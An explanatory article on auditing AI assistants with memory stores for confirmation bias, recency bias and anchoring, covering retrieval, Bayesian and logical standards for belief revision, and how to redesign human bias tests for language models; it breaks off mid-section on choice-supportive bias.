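# Testing AI memory and belief revision for confirmation bias, recency bias and anchoring

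## What is an audit of memory and belief for cognitive bias?

An audit of memory and belief for cognitive bias is a controlled test of an AI system that stores information, looks it up later and uses it to answer questions. The auditor changes one thing that should not affect the answer, such as the order of the evidence, and checks whether the answer changes. Psychologists devised these tests to find out whether people look mainly for evidence that agrees with them (confirmation bias), give too much weight to what is recent (recency bias) or stay close to whatever they heard first (anchoring). Most of the AI systems tested run on large language models, which are programs that generate text one piece at a time from the text they receive. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also run on these models.

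One invented example can illustrate all three tests. A manufacturing firm has an AI assistant that keeps notes on its suppliers. The assistant has twelve notes on one supplier, a valve maker. Six support the claim that the supplier is reliable ("All forty valves in the January order passed inspection") and six count against it ("The March order arrived nine days late"). A manager asks the assistant whether the supplier is reliable.

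### From a note to an answer

A language model answers using what it learned in training and the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. An earlier conversation has no effect on today's answer unless something puts it back into the window. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls a single window "far too small" for agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. The usual remedy is a memory store, a set of records outside the model that software can search and copy from. A larger window can't replace a memory store. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Remember* that a memory system also has to determine what to keep, when to update it, how to handle conflicting records and what to delete.

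The late delivery in March is first mentioned in a conversation: "They were nine days late again last week." Stored in those words, the remark would be nearly useless six months later, since nobody could tell who "they" were or which week it was. *LYCHEEMEMORY V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gathers several exchanges on one topic and has a language model turn them into self-contained records, with names in place of pronouns, calendar dates in place of "last week", and a link back to the original words. The documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a design that leaves more to the model. Claude can ask to view, create, edit or delete files in a folder, and the developer's application carries out each request and returns the result as text. In both designs, selection happens when records are made, so a remark that was never recorded cannot be used later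 as evidence.

When the manager asks the question months later, a retriever selects which of the twelve notes to show the model. A lexical retriever ranks notes by the words they share with the query. The best-known formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words than to common ones and corrects for the length of the text. Given the query "Is the valve supplier reliable?", it will favour notes that contain "valve", "supplier" and "reliable", and it may rank "The March order arrived nine days late" at the bottom because that note contains none of those words.

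A dense retriever works differently. A neural network turns the query and every note into a long list of numbers, an embedding, trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then compares the lists, commonly by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the query and $d$ is the embedding of the note. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Late delivery is closely related to reliability, so the March note can score well without sharing any words with the question. Many systems combine the two methods or add filters for date and topic.

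Suppose the retriever passes on the top four notes. The model reads those four along with the question and writes its answer, and the other eight have no effect unless the assistant searches again. If all four are favourable, "yes, quite reliable" is a fair reading of a lopsided selection. Somebody who looked only at the answer would blame the model's reading of the notes instead of the retriever's selection.

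Researchers who study memory systems have therefore begun to measure the steps separately. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) scored eight systems on whether they retrieved the stored evidence needed to answer a question, rather than on their answers. The evidence was often old or spread over many turns of conversation, so ranking one relevant record first was often not enough. *MemAudit* (2026) compared what an auditor could reconstruct about a user from an agent's whole store and from the top retrieved records alone. The agents completed nearly all their tasks, even though the auditor could recover only a moderate amount from the full stores and substantially less from the top records, so good answers are weak evidence of a good memory.

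People tend to forget the last step, in which the assistant, having answered, may write something back to memory, perhaps "Supplier has delivery problems." This turns one late order into a general trait, which the next query may retrieve as if it were an observation. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 records that memory systems had written from conversations. Even after a search of the earlier history, between 17 and 21 per cent of the records went beyond what the history supported. One woman who hoped to found a sports academy was recorded as actively building it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar drift in which repeated summarising turns a mild preference into a strong one.

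Some rewriting is deliberate and useful. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT revises its memories in the background, for example by putting a note about a July trip to Singapore into the past tense once July is over. But because of rewriting, an auditor can't assume what the store contains. According to *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), the same experiences can produce qualitatively different memories depending on the order and grouping of the updates. An auditor who wants six notes on each side has to put them in the store directly or count them after the system has finished rewriting.

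### What "belief" means here

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model believes anything, but an audit can go ahead without settling the question. The auditor measures an expressed belief, which is the answer the system gives or the probability it states. If the assistant puts the chance that the supplier is reliable at 0.6, that is its expressed belief. Belief revision is the change in that figure after new evidence, such as a drop to 0.45 after another late order.

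Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a stated probability like the 0.6 is connected to anything else the system does or is just a string of characters. They took cases from medicine, a game of hidden roles and social science, and asked each model sixteen different questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability, some for a decision and some for a bet at given odds. They then inferred a single number per case from part of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. Stated probabilities were a relatively good measure of the underlying number, most clearly in the strong models.

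In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and then, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured everything relevant the model had extracted from the case, the decision should give no further clue to the true diagnosis. The decisions did give further clues, so the probabilities left out some relevant information, though not much in the strongest models.

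In the valve supplier example, an auditor could therefore ask the model for the probability, then ask in a fresh conversation whether to place the next order. If a manipulation changes the probability but not the answer about the order, it may not affect the decisions people care about.

### What makes an error a bias

Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, trace the word "bias" from its everyday sense of unfair preference to its main sense in research on judgment, a systematic deviation from a standard such as the rules of probability. In an audit, the auditor first states a standard for handling evidence correctly, and a cognitive bias is a systematic deviation from that standard.

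Bias is systematic, which distinguishes it from noise. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question about the same notes might produce 0.55, then 0.70, then 0.60. Averaging over more runs reduces this random error, but it doesn't remove a bias, which keeps shifting the average in the same direction. The philosopher Thomas Kelly builds a general theory on this idea in *Bias: A Philosophical Study*. On his account, a referee who calls the same collision one way or the other at random is incompetent but not biased.

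Kelly's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises a good objection to the theory. A referee who always gets a certain foul wrong, for both teams alike, departs systematically from the rules, yet most people would call the referee bad at the job rather than biased. Similarly, an assistant that rated every supplier five points too low would be miscalibrated but hardly partial. The bias tests below mostly avoid this difficulty because they present the same evidence under two conditions and check for a difference in treatment, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "bias".

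In writing about AI, "bias" more often refers to prejudice against social groups than to cognitive bias. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, study this prejudice in systems with a memory store. They gave the system a hundred everyday tasks, some containing slanted remarks about social groups, and after every twenty tasks they tested how it decided matters such as the salaries of equally qualified people. The prejudice grew as memories accumulated. Their standard is equal treatment of groups, which is separate from weighing evidence well. An assistant could treat every group alike and still ignore half its notes on a supplier, or weigh those notes perfectly and still be prejudiced about the supplier's nationality.

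The standard is the hardest part of the definition to specify. One burst valve may matter more than six punctual deliveries, so 0.5 is not necessarily the correct answer when there are six notes on each side. Preferring newer notes is not always a mistake either, and OpenAI considers staying current one sign of a good memory.

### Three tests on the same twelve notes

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, show what the general scheme looks like in practice. They generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question, a known answer and between 19 and 29 short documents. Because the names and facts were new, a model could hardly answer from training. Hidden labels marked which answer each document supported. Within a world Xiao and Yu held the question and the documents fixed, changed one starting condition (the order of the search results,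 for instance, or a wrong hypothesis from the user), and logged the queries the system wrote, the documents the search returned, the documents the system opened and its final answer. The size of an effect is an average difference between paired runs:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}\left[Z_w(h_1)-Z_w(h_0)\right]$$

$Z_w$ is 1 if the outcome of interest occurs in world $w$ and 0 if it doesn't. The two conditions are $h_1$ and $h_0$. If the assistant approves 70 of a hundred invented suppliers under one condition and 55 under the other, $\Delta$ is 0.15.

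To test for confirmation bias, the auditor can send the store two matched queries, "Find evidence that the valve supplier is reliable" and "Find evidence that the valve supplier is unreliable", keeping everything else the same. The auditor records how many favourable and unfavourable notes each query returns. An uneven pair is suspicious, such as four favourable notes out of four for the first query but only two unfavourable notes out of four for the second. A one-sided list is not a fault in itself, because a request for complaints should return complaints. The auditor also logs which kind of query the assistant writes on its own. These tests cover how the assistant finds evidence, but *CogBias* (2026), a study of such biases in language models, defines confirmation bias as "preferential acceptance of confirmatory evidence", which happens after the evidence is found. Hahn and Harris warn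 that finding evidence and evaluating it call for quite different standards, so an assistant's score on matched queries doesn't show how it would treat a complaint it had read.

To test for recency bias, the auditor keeps the wording of the twelve notes but reassigns their dates between runs, so that the unfavourable notes are the newest in half the runs and the oldest in the other half. The audit records which notes were retrieved, the age of every note, and the final answer. If the retriever keeps returning last month's notes over equally relevant ones from last year, age is affecting the selection. If the verdict on the supplier also changes with the dates, age is affecting the belief. This is a bias only if the events in the notes don't justify it. If the supplier had changed owners in June, for example, the later notes would deserve more weight, so the auditor has to write notes that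 give no such reason to favour the newer ones.

To test for anchoring, the auditor skips the retriever and places all twelve notes in the context window, once with the six favourable notes first and once with the six unfavourable ones first. The auditor records the assistant's stated probability at the end, and preferably after each note as well. If the assistant finishes at 0.70 when the favourable notes come first and at 0.55 when the unfavourable ones do, the gap of 0.15 comes from the order, and its direction shows that the early notes had more influence. A gap in the opposite direction would mean that the later notes had more influence, which is also a recency effect, but one based on reading order rather than age in the store. In a variant, the auditor puts a single number before the notes, such as a colleague's guess that 90 per cent of orders arrive on time, and measures how far the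 assistant's own estimate moves towards it.

In all three tests, the assistant must not learn from the audit. If it stored its first verdict on the supplier, the second run would start with thirteen notes. Ma and colleagues prevented this by letting their systems read from memory but not write to it during each evaluation. Starting every run from a fresh copy of the store also works.

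## When is uneven recall or a slow change of mind a mistake?

The usual standard for changing a belief is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that is easiest to use in odds. If the assistant gives the valve supplier a 0.8 chance of being reliable, the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4:1. When evidence arrives, the rule multiplies the old odds by a number that stands for the strength of that evidence:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\lnot H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \lnot H)}$$

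Here $H$ is the claim that the supplier is reliable, $\lnot H$ is its denial and $E$ is the evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a faultless January order is four times as likely from a reliable supplier as from an unreliable one, its ratio is 4. If a late order is half as likely from a reliable supplier, its ratio is 1/2.

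### The same notes in a different order

The assistant starts at even odds, 1:1. If it reads about the January order first, the odds go to 4:1, and the late order then brings them down to 2:1. If it reads about the late order first, the odds fall to 1:2 and then rise to 2:1. Either way it ends with a probability of two thirds, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

The result doesn't depend on the two pieces of evidence being independent. The probability of seeing both, if the claim is true, splits into steps in two ways:

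$$P(E_1\mid H)\,P(E_2\mid H,E_1)=P(E_1,E_2\mid H)=P(E_2\mid H)\,P(E_1\mid H,E_2)$$

The same holds if the claim is false, so the final odds must be the same in either order, though the individual steps can differ. If two notes describe the same late delivery, whichever comes first halves the odds and the other changes nothing. An auditor who compares how much one note changes the odds in each order can therefore find a difference that Bayes' rule allows.

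This standard covers the notes the model has read. To apply it to recall, suppose that each of the six favourable notes has a ratio of 2, each of the six unfavourable ones has a ratio of 1/2, and all twelve are independent. The whole store then supports even odds. If the retriever returns only four favourable notes, a model that multiplies correctly arrives at odds of 16:1, or a probability of 0.94. Its mistake is to treat selected notes as a random sample. Someone who knew that the search favoured good news would take that into account, since even a mediocre supplier with a dozen notes on file could have four good ones.

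Recalled notes should lead to the answer that the whole store supports, and an even split can fail to do this. Suppose three of the six unfavourable notes turn out to describe one late order. The store now holds six favourable facts and four unfavourable ones, which gives odds of 4:1. Recalling three favourable notes and one unfavourable note also gives 4:1, but recalling two of each gives the wrong odds, 1:1.

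### How far a belief should move

A system can be unaffected by the order of evidence and still revise its beliefs too little. The psychologist Ward Edwards's 1968 essay *Conservatism in human information processing* discusses a problem that shows this in people. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone takes one of the bags and draws twelve chips at random, putting each back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How probable is it that this is the mostly red bag?

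Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and each blue chip 3/7, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips give odds of $(7/3)^4$, about 30:1, or a probability of about 0.97. Most people answered around 0.7, which would be the right answer after a single red chip. Edwards called this conservatism. People changed their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule prescribes, but not by enough.

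A simple way to express the shortfall is to raise each likelihood ratio to a power $c$:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times(\text{likelihood ratio})^{c}$$

A Bayesian has $c=1$. The people who answered 0.7 had $c=1/4$, as if they had used one chip in four. A system with a constant $c$ of 1/2 would reach odds of about 1.4:1 on the two supplier notes above in either order, so it would pass the order test even though it gave all the evidence too little weight.

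But people do not have a constant $c$. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found in three experiments that conservatism shrank as each piece of evidence became less informative. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. An audit that used only strong evidence could therefore find that a system updates too little and miss that it overreacts to weak evidence.

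In a passage that Sommer (2024) quotes on a research poster, Edwards argues that the error arises because people "perceive each datum accurately" but go wrong when they combine the data. An auditor can test an AI system for the same pattern by asking it to weigh each note alone, then multiplying those weights and comparing the product with the system's verdict on the full set.

A slow change of mind can also be correct. Suppose a long record of good deliveries has put the odds that a supplier is reliable at 9:1. If each late order has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, the odds fall to 4.5, then 2.25, then 1.125, and only the fourth late order takes them below even. An assistant should therefore keep its favourable verdict through the first three. If the ratio were 0.8 instead, it would take ten late orders to change the verdict, and the notes give no way to tell which ratio is right. The bookbag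 problem has a definite answer because its author states what is in each bag and how the chips are drawn, but supplier notes rarely include the information needed to work out a likelihood ratio.

### A check that needs no answer key

One consequence of Bayes' rule helps when nobody knows the correct likelihood ratios. A Bayesian cannot expect its own belief to move in a known direction. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident now. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and it takes one line to derive:

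$$\sum_{e}P(e)\,P(H\mid e)=\sum_{e}P(H,e)=P(H)$$

The left side is the average of the beliefs the reasoner might hold after seeing the next piece of evidence $e$, weighted by how likely it thinks each possible $e$ is. The right side is its present belief.

The bags show how a belief can be more likely to rise than fall even though its expected value stays the same. After one red chip, the probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 0.7, and the next chip is more likely to be red (0.58) than blue (0.42). Another red chip would raise the probability only to about 0.84, while a blue one would lower it to 0.5. The average of these two results, weighted by how likely each is, is still 0.7.

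He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to measure entrenched belief in language models. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a different test from it. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 0.5 and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, average movement must equal the average reduction in uncertainty. For example, someone watching two fair coin tosses might want to know whether both will be heads. Their belief starts at 0.25. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the reduction in uncertainty from 0.25 × 0.75 to zero.

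A person's beliefs move too much if they keep changing without the person becoming more certain, and too little if the person becomes certain without their beliefs having changed much. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, both underreaction and a strong enough confirmation bias (which they model as overweighting the prior belief) cause too little movement. When they applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that beliefs moved about 20 per cent too much.

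The test can't detect a fault in moves that start at exactly 0.5, so a system that always went from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass, although its moves are predictable. The test also needs probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that it can't rule out any sequence of estimates of a quantity, such as expected days of delay, unless the tester knows something about the possible range. And the martingale property averages over all the evidence that might have arrived. If an auditor always follows a favourable opening with bad news, the system's belief should fall each time, even though the fall is predictable.

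Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the other. The economist Martin Cripps treats order-independence and the martingale property as separate criteria for updating rules. If an assistant learns correctly from the first note and ignores the rest, its belief never moves predictably, because it stays fixed after that note, but its final answer depends on which note came first. If an assistant instead gives every note half its proper weight, it reaches the same final belief in any order, but its belief tends to keep moving in the direction it has already gone, because it has left evidence unused.

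### When the newest record should win

Bayes' rule deals in degrees of belief, whereas many records in a memory store are flat statements, such as "The supplier's office is in Leeds." Logicians have a separate theory for revising those. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it goes by their initials, AGM. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the standard account. AGM represents beliefs as a set of sentences $K$, together with everything that follows from them. To revise by a new sentence $p$, the reasoner first gives up enough of $K$ to make room for it and then adds it:

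$$K*p=(K\div\lnot p)+p$$

Success, one of the basic AGM postulates, requires that revising beliefs by a sentence $p$ always produce a set of beliefs that includes $p$. An AGM reasoner that hears "the supplier is reliable" and then "the supplier is unreliable" therefore ends up believing the second, and reversing the order reverses its final belief. An order test would register this as the largest possible recency effect, even though the reasoner has followed its rules exactly.

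Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added postulates for repeated revision. One requires that if a later sentence contradicts an earlier one, the resulting beliefs be the same as if the earlier one had never arrived.

Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, object that always favoring the newest item makes little sense when the facts stay fixed. Someone who comes home to three phone messages from friends about the same party has no reason to trust the last message most. For an event in ancient history, an older report may deserve more weight because its author lived closer to the time of the event. They propose ranking all items by reliability and merging them, so that the newest item wins only when being newer makes it more reliable. All the postulates for repeated revision that they examine follow from this approach, except Darwiche and Pearl's rule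 about contradictions.

Other logicians have also relaxed Success. Makinson proposed a version in which new input cannot overturn certain core beliefs. Schwind and Konieczny, in *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision*, require the same result whatever order the inputs arrive in, for applications where recency has no link with reliability. Konieczny, Perrotin and Pino Pérez, in *Belief Reconfiguration*, track who sent each message, check each source against known facts, and give priority to the sources that do well.

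For a memory store, much of the disagreement disappears once the auditor checks what time each record describes. In the encyclopedia's example, a table has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. Someone who learns that there is a book on the table can conclude that there is no magazine. But if they learn instead that a visitor has since put a book there, they can't rule out the magazine, because it may still be underneath. Logicians call the first change revision and the second updating. Attaching a time to every sentence is a simple way to keep them apart.

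Always trusting the newest record can work for an address, which may change, but fail for a date of birth, which can't. Suppose an assistant's memory has an address in Leeds from 2023 and one in Hull from 2026. Both can be correct for their year, and a letter posted today should go to Hull. Now suppose the memory also has a birth certificate that puts the founder's birth in 1961 and a newer chat message claiming it was really 1965. At most one can be right, and the assistant should trust the certificate even though it is decades older.

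### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Bayes' rule, as stated above, takes the evidence as certain. An inspector who glimpses a valve in bad light may only become more confident that it is cracked. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If the glimpse leaves the probability of $E$ at $q$, then

$$P_{\text{new}}(H)=q\,P(H\mid E)+(1-q)\,P(H\mid\lnot E)$$

*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) compares Jeffrey's rule with one from Judea Pearl. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases but also comes out positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. A clear positive result raises the probability of disease to about 15 per cent. If someone reads the result in the dark and is 80 per cent sure that it is positive, Jeffrey's rule gives a 12 per cent chance of disease, and Pearl's gives 3 per cent.

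The gap is so large because the "80 per cent" means something different in each rule. In Jeffrey's rule, it is the final probability that the test was positive. In Pearl's, it is the strength of a clue that favours a positive result by 4 to 1. Only about 6 per cent of tests come out positive, so even after that clue a positive result is only about 20 per cent likely. Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as a way of correcting a belief and Pearl's as a way of improving it, and concedes that it often remains unclear which one to use.

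The choice between Pearl's rule and Jeffrey's matters for an audit because only Pearl's always gives the same answer regardless of the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose two inspectors look at the same valve. Starting from even odds, the first alone would put the chance of a crack at 0.8, and the second alone would put it at one third. If the assistant treats each figure as a correction, the later figure replaces the earlier one, so the assistant finishes at one third if the second inspector reports last and at 0.8 if the first does.

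In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed a remedy, which is to feed in the strength of the evidence and not the probability it should lead to. Each possibility $x$ has a probability $\mu(x)$, and the new evidence supplies a weight $\ell(x)$:

$$\mu_{\text{new}}(x)=\frac{\mu(x)\,\ell(x)}{\sum_{z}\mu(z)\,\ell(z)}$$

Weights multiply, so their order makes no difference. The inspectors' reports become factors of 4 and 1/2, and the odds of a crack end at 2:1 whichever report comes first, as they did with the two supplier notes. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) applies the same requirement, that order should not matter, to methods that train language models on human preferences. One of these methods, Nash learning from human feedback, fails it, so a model trained this way in stages might turn out differently if the stages came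 in another order.

It is easy to pick the wrong measure of strength. Wagner (2021), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, says that Jeffrey made a subtle error when he tried to secure order-independence with "relevance quotients", which divide an event's new probability by its old one. Such quotients need care. If a report raises a belief from 0.5 to 0.8, the quotient is 1.6, but multiplying a belief of 0.8 by 1.6 would give 1.28, which isn't a probability.

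Order can also be evidence. Jacobs compares "Alice is pregnant; Bob visits Alice" with "Bob visits Alice; Alice is pregnant." Both versions contain the same sentences, but they suggest different stories. Search engines usually put the most relevant result first, and salespeople put the best news first. Someone who knows this gets different evidence from different orders, so Bayes' rule allows different conclusions. An auditor who wants the order to carry no information should shuffle the notes and tell the system that they were shuffled.

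### Bias as a restriction on revision

*Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (Papadamos and Gierasimczuk, 2023) defines biased revision precisely by taking revision methods that work and restricting them. The reasoner in its model has a list of possible worlds, ranked by plausibility, and believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. It receives true observations one at a time, and eventually receives every observable truth. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the actual world and stays there.

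The starting point is three unbiased methods of belief revision. Conditioning deletes every possible world that conflicts with the new observation. Lexicographic revision keeps all the worlds but ranks those that fit the observation above those that don't. Minimal revision promotes only the most plausible of the worlds that fit. Conditioning and lexicographic revision can solve every problem that any method can solve, but minimal revision cannot solve some of them.

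To add confirmation bias, Papadamos and Gierasimczuk give each proposition a stubbornness number $D$. An unbiased reasoner has $D=1$ for everything. A reasoner with $D=3$ for "the supplier is reliable" ignores the contrary observation until it has arrived three times:

$$R_{CB}(\mathbb{B},\sigma\cdot p)=\begin{cases}R_1\big(R_{CB}(\mathbb{B},\sigma),\,p\big) & \text{if } n_p\ge D(\lnot p)\\ R_{CB}(\mathbb{B},\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

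$\mathbb{B}$ is the starting ranking, $\sigma$ the observations so far, $p$ the new one, $R_1$ one step of the unbiased method and $n_p$ the number of times $p$ has arrived, including now. (The printed formula leaves the present arrival out of the count, which would make even an unbiased reasoner wait for a repeat.)

A simple example proves that stubbornness can keep a reasoner from finding the truth. Suppose there are four possible worlds that differ on two yes-or-no facts, $D=2$ throughout, and each true observation arrives exactly once. The stubborn reasoner never revises anything, while plain conditioning finds the actual world. If every observation recurs forever, the stubborn reasoner eventually finds it too.

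That reliance on repetition suggests a way to tell stubbornness from a well-founded prior. The Bayesian who started at 9:1 needed four separate late orders to change its verdict and would not have changed it after four copies of one note, whereas a reasoner with $D=4$ would have. An auditor can repeat the same counter-evidence several times in one condition, present fresh counter-evidence of equal strength in another, and see which changes the answer.

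Papadamos and Gierasimczuk use "anchoring" for the influence of the most recent information, which is nearly the reverse of its usual meaning. Their anchored reasoner considers only the most plausible worlds that fit the latest observation, and if several tie, it picks one at random and ranks it first. Suppose a valve bursts, a bad casting and a bad fitting are equally plausible causes, and the reasoner guesses the casting. With luck, it reaches the right answer several observations early. In the conditioning version, though, it discards every other possibility when it guesses, so a wrong guess is permanent, which is close to anchoring in the usual sense.

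Papadamos and Gierasimczuk also ran simulations on small random problems, in series of 200, with about five worlds and twelve possible observations each. Unbiased conditioning found the actual world in 94 to 98 per cent of runs. The biased methods generally did worse, except for anchored minimal revision. When the reasoners could make only a limited number of revisions, the anchored methods beat the unbiased ones. So a restriction that counts as a bias when time is unlimited can be a sensible shortcut when time is limited. Stubbornness can also be useful, as in a login system designed to allow three wrong passwords before it treats the user as an impostor and locks the account.

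### Naming the standard before the test

Suppose an audit gives the assistant the two inspectors' reports, 0.8 and then one third, and the assistant's final estimate is one third. If the second report was meant to replace the first, that estimate is correct. If the inspectors worked independently, the correct answer was two thirds, and the assistant shows a large recency effect. If the second inspector was known to be careless, even two thirds is too low. An auditor who chooses among these readings after seeing the result can choose whether to report a bias.

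Before running an audit, the auditor must therefore write down which facts can change over time, how reliable each source is, whether the order of the evidence carries information, and which final belief, or range of beliefs, will count as correct. The system needs the same information about the sources and the order. For example, it can't be expected to discount a careless inspector's report without knowing that the inspector is careless.

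## Can a test made for people be given to a machine?

A psychologist who designs a bias test assumes that the people taking it have probably never seen the questions, will forget some of what they read, and can't take the test a second time as if it were the first. None of these assumptions holds for language models, so an auditor has to redesign the test instead of copying it.

Anchoring shows how much has to change. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, first asked French students for plain estimates, such as the average number of births per day in France. Later in the session, the test multiplied each student's estimate by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8, asked whether the true number was higher or lower than the result, and asked for the estimate again. If $E_1$ is the first estimate, $A$ the anchor and $E_2$ the second estimate, the anchoring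 score is

$$\frac{E_2-E_1}{A-E_1}$$

The printed formula has the numerator the wrong way round. A student who guesses 1,000, sees an anchor of 1,800 and then guesses 1,200 scores 0.25. The average was 0.13, but Berthet dropped all scores below 0 or above 1, about an eighth of the total. Without the negative scores, even students who changed their guesses at random would average above zero.

The students could also remember their first estimates and try to be consistent. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving the model the two versions of a question in separate conversations. In one example, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company has to choose what percentage of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The control version asks only for the percentage. The treatment version is the same except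 that it first asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?"

### Building the test

The auditor's first job is to remove well-known questions, because they were probably in the model's training data. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on classic probability puzzles and then on disguised versions. The models were almost perfect on most of the classics, but their accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on the disguised versions.

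One of the disguised puzzles reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a booby prize, and the contestant does better to switch. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep. The contestant wants the golden sheep, but the host can't tell the two sheep apart. The host opens another door, chosen at random from those with a sheep behind them, and reveals the ordinary sheep. This result was certain if the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, but had only an even chance if it hides the car. The odds are therefore 2:1 in favour of staying, yet several models recommended switching. Memorisation had made the models seem to reason well on the original puzzle and badly on the variant.

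Changing the surface details of a puzzle may not be enough, since Avena and colleagues found that stronger models sometimes recognised the source anyway. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) makes a very small change of this kind to the Linda problem, a well-known test in which people judge it more likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. It gives the model a worked example about Linda, then replaces Linda with Bob and checks whether the model's success on a further problem changes. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends writing several versions that say the same thing in different words, and treats a difference in scores as a sign of retrieval from training data. Ordinary sensitivity to wording could produce the same difference, though. Invented facts are safer, as in Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds.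 For the supplier audit, this means inventing the valve maker, its orders and its late deliveries.

Next, the auditor makes pairs that differ in only one feature, which is harder than it sounds. In *CogBias*, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) distinguished biased prompts from control prompts more than 99 per cent of the time. But the control prompts also contained an extra instruction to think carefully, and the probe had only learned to detect that instruction. In the corrected experiment, both prompts contained reasoning advice of the same form, but one encouraged a mental shortcut and the other discouraged it.

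The order of the answer options also needs balancing. The three models in *CogBias* picked the first option in 77 to 79 per cent of opinion questions, compared with about 37 per cent expected by chance. If an auditor always listed "reliable" before "unreliable", this tendency would look like a bias in favour of the supplier. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, reversed the options at random in half their trials and corrected for the reversal when scoring.

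Machines have a large advantage over people as test subjects because they can be reset between trials. Berthet tried to measure framing, the effect of describing the same choice in terms of gains or losses, by giving each student both descriptions at different points in the session. The average effect was only 0.22 on a scale that ran to 5, perhaps because students noticed the repetition. In a second study, Berthet disguised the pairs, for example by turning a runaway self-driving vehicle into a derailing train, and the effect rose to 0.94. The second group was also older, and the test had twice as many problems, so the disguise may not explain the whole increase. With a machine, the auditor can start a new conversation with a fresh copy of the memory store and reuse the same problem.

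The auditor can also change a memory and replay the trial. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that researchers can alter the options or their order and observe the effect on the same model. An auditor could delete the note about the late March order, ask about the supplier again, and check the retrieval log to see which note replaced it. A psychologist cannot remove one memory from a person and repeat the trial. The comparison requires the same model both times, so the auditor should record the exact version, as *CogBias* does for GPT-4o-mini.

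Finally, the auditor repeats the trials to measure chance variation. Many studies set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. This makes the answers nearly repeatable, but it hides how much they would vary in ordinary use. A repeatable answer can also still depend on incidental details of wording. So the auditor needs repeated runs at the system's normal settings as well as many different scenarios. Malberg and colleagues used 200 management scenarios for each of 30 biases, with five versions of each scenario, or 30,000 tests in all. They checked 300 by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic.

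### A memory test without forgetting

Sometimes this recipe fails because the human test depends on a weakness that the machine doesn't have. People tend to remember the options they chose as better than they were, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. In the usual experiment, a person chooses between pairs of options, such as two cars, each with a list of good and bad features ("very comfortable seats", "unidentified rattling sound"). Later the person must say which option each feature belonged to. Someone with the bias will attribute good features to the chosen car and bad ones to the rejected car.

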